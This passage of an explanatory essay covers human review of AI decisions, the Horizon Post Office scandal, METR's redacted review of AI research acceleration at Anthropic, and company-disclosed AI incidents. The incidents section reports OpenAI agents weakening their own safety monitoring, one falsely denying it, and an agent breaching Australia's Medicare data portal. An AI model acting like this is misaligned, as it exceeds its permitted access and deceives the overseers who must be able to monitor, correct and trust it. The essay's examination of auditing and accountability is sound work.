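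A lender could supply some of the missing feedback by planting errors in its old files and telling officers the right answer, along with the AI's recommendation, as soon as they have decided. An officer who has seen the AI fail to take account of four letters in ten has a reason to open the next one. A supplier's statement that the model is "95 per cent accurate" does not give the officer that reason.

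### How the people decided about see it

Applicants know far less than officers. Most will never see the record, and they judge the process from a short description of who decided. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Delft University of Technology, examined how that description affects them. It used the scenario of a city looking for illegal holiday rentals, modelled on a system that Amsterdam had planned but not deployed.

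The researchers separated trust from perceived trustworthiness, which they divided into ability (whether the decision-maker has the skills), benevolence (whether it means well towards the person judging it) and integrity (whether it follows acceptable principles). They first interviewed 21 people who let out their homes. Nineteen judged ability by whether a person or a machine was deciding, and eight said civil servants could correct the system's errors. Twenty judged integrity by the grounds for the decision. One objected that the size of a flat and a neighbour's complaint do not prove that anyone let it illegally.

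In the main experiment, 223 people each read one of eight scenarios. In half of the scenarios, the AI system's output automatically triggered a warning letter to the owner. In the other half, a civil servant evaluated the output and decided whether to send the letter. The scenarios also differed in whether the system followed fixed rules or calculated a probability, and in whether its data were public or came from sources such as street cameras.

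People rated a civil servant working with AI as more able and more benevolent than AI alone. They probably also saw the combination as having more integrity, but that result came from an unplanned analysis. Those who saw more ability and integrity also thought the process was fairer. Despite what the interviewees had said, neither the type of model nor the source of the data had a clear effect of its own on perceived integrity. Earlier studies had found no significant difference in perceived fairness between full automation and systems that a person only supervised, so it may matter that the civil servant in this study made each decision.

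Participants read that the civil servant used their own judgement, but not how often civil servants disagreed with the system. The same description could apply to clerks at an employment office in Poland, who overrode the computer in fewer than one case in 100. Adding a person can therefore improve people's opinion of a process even if that person changes nothing. The scenarios were hypothetical, and someone who had just received a wrong warning might judge the process more harshly.

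Separation of duties gives an applicant more than reassurance if someone who took no part in the original decision can reverse it. A record helps if the applicant can see the facts in it. If the record wrongly lists two missed payments, a refused borrower can recognise them as someone else's faster than anyone at the lender can.

### Horizon and the sub-postmasters

Britain's worst recent case of misplaced trust in records involved Horizon, accounting software that used no AI. The company that became Fujitsu's British arm built it, and the Post Office introduced it in branches from 1999. Sub-postmasters, most of them self-employed shopkeepers, ran the branches and had to cover any shortfall that Horizon showed. Faults in the software created some of those shortfalls. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, false accounting or fraud in cases that relied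 on Horizon data. The Post Office had prosecuted about 700 of them.

In England and Wales, the Post Office was the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor, and it controlled access to the evidence. Fujitsu held the detailed transaction data and a list of known errors. Sub-postmasters saw mainly the totals and had to declare them correct at the end of each accounting period. A sub-postmaster who could not explain a shortfall in effect had to pay it or sign for money that was not there, and the signed account then became evidence of false accounting.

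Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, asked the Post Office for help with unexplained shortfalls and refused to pay them. He had signed the accounts, and he had no lawyer in court. In 2007 the High Court ordered him to repay about £26,000 and pay the Post Office's legal costs of £321,000, which bankrupted him.

In December 2019, in a civil case brought by Alan Bates and more than 500 other sub-postmasters, the High Court found that Fujitsu staff could also insert or alter branch transactions remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing, and that some inserted entries could look as though the branch had made them. As late as 2015, the Post Office had publicly denied that anyone could do this. Yet in 2010, Post Office and Fujitsu staff had considered dealing with a fault that affected about 60 branches by writing a correction into each branch's accounts from outside. They warned in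 a note that this could lead to questions about tampering.

A hash chain might have exposed edits to old entries, but it would also have preserved any false shortfall. The sub-postmasters needed a copy of the transactions that neither the Post Office nor Fujitsu could alter, a list of every remote access, and the error log, which the Post Office resisted handing over during the civil case. A lender that holds the only record of a disputed refusal has similar power over the applicant, and over the officer if it blames the officer.

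### The presumption that computers work

The law made the sub-postmasters' position worse. Until 2000, a prosecutor in England and Wales who relied on computer records had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule on the advice of the Law Commission, which thought it burdensome and of little use. Courts then went back to presuming that a computer had been working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. The sub-postmasters could seldom produce such evidence because their accuser or its supplier had it.

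A system that is reliable in general can still be unreliable in the cases that reach a court. Suppose a network has 12,000 branches that each submit monthly accounts, or 144,000 accounts a year. If the software creates a large false shortfall in one account in 5,000, that makes about 29 false shortfalls a year. If theft causes another 29, half of the people under suspicion are innocent, even though the software gets 99.98 per cent of accounts right. A court that presumes the computer is working relies on that overall rate, but the software is right in only about 50 per cent of the accounts that put someone under suspicion.

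Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland by statute in May 2024, and Scotland passed its own law. The public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of its report in July 2025. That volume covered the harm to sub-postmasters and their compensation. The inquiry left how the scandal happened and who was responsible for a later volume.

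The presumption was still in force in January 2025, after the convictions had been overturned, when the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change it. The ministry suggested treating evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's balances, differently from material that a device captures, such as a text message or a breathalyser reading. An AI system's estimate of default risk would count as software-generated evidence, and its written reasons for a refusal arguably would too.

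### METR's look inside Anthropic

AI companies keep most of the records about their own systems, and regulators and the public mostly learn what the companies choose to publish. A partial exception came on 5 November 2026, when METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic.

METR had unusual access. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reproduces METR's own list, which includes test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, internal surveys and about 15 staff interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. With significant uncertainty, it attributed most of the speed-up to the use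 of AI in the research.

Readers can check only part of this. The terms set out in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) let Anthropic remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that explaining what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", and that this would worsen the risks that worry METR. McCandlish also called the material commercially sensitive and accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

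The stated reason for the redaction is plausible, because a competitor would want a detailed account of how to speed up AI research. But the same wording would also cover material that was merely embarrassing, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Outsiders can't tell which kind of material was blacked out.

METR also compared the public and private versions of the risk report Anthropic issued in August. The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and judged it more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public sentence was therefore consistent with the company's best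 guess but omitted how close that guess was to two.

METR judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought that they had plausibly already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

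### Incidents that a company reports about itself

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes reports on cases where its AI agents misbehave. By 16 October 2026 it had released 19, most of them about events in May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). This is more than many companies disclose about their failures, and some of it is unflattering. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that agents twice treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one then falsely denied doing so.

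The total of 19 includes only the incidents that OpenAI found and chose to publish. An outsider would need a second list from someone else to find out how many are missing, just as an auditor compares a lender's audit trail with the post room's count of letters.

The people affected by an incident may be able to supply such a list, but only if they know to look. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reports in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the company did not tell the Australian government until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Even a complete and honest account in September could not make up for the months in which officials might have examined their own logs, while the traces were fresh,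 and decided for themselves whether the effects were minor.

After a June incident involving one of Anthropic's internal research models, American legislators asked the company, in a follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments and who, if anyone, was responsible for reading them. They also asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular, an outside security firm, had noticed unexpected traffic before 23 July. According to the letter, Anthropic's first reply had not addressed that question. The legislators pointed out that on 26 August OpenAI had published a full technical report on its own incident.

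### What an outside evaluator adds

An evaluator who reads the private record can compare it with the public one. Without that comparison, nobody outside Anthropic could have known that its August report left out how plausible a doubling was. The company also has a reason to write its next public report more carefully if it expects METR to read both versions again.

METR had also secured the right to state that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on them. It used that right, and described each redaction that was important to its conclusions. This works rather like giving an outsider a count of the records in an audit trail, because the company can remove contents but cannot hide that something is missing. Without such a right, a reader could not tell an unredacted report from a heavily redacted one.

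METR has shown some willingness to disagree with the companies it reviews. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with too few people and poorly framed questions. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments. But it does accept access and free use of models from the companies it examines, and it cannot do this kind of work without a company's permission, so a harsh review could put future work at risk.

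The larger weakness is that Anthropic chose much of what METR saw. The company withheld information in a few cases, and the interviews excluded particularly sensitive subjects. METR's view of what might slow AI progress changed several times as it received more detailed data, so it put little confidence in its final view. Unlike an auditor who draws a random sample of files, METR had no reliable way to estimate what it had not been shown.

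A second reader with different interests could check METR's work without publishing anything a competitor could use. On 27 November, the British House of Commons committee that covers business and science asked Anthropic for the full report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), declined on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work and called this a trade-off. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day that reasons for keeping material from the public do not justify keeping it from a parliamentary committee, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.
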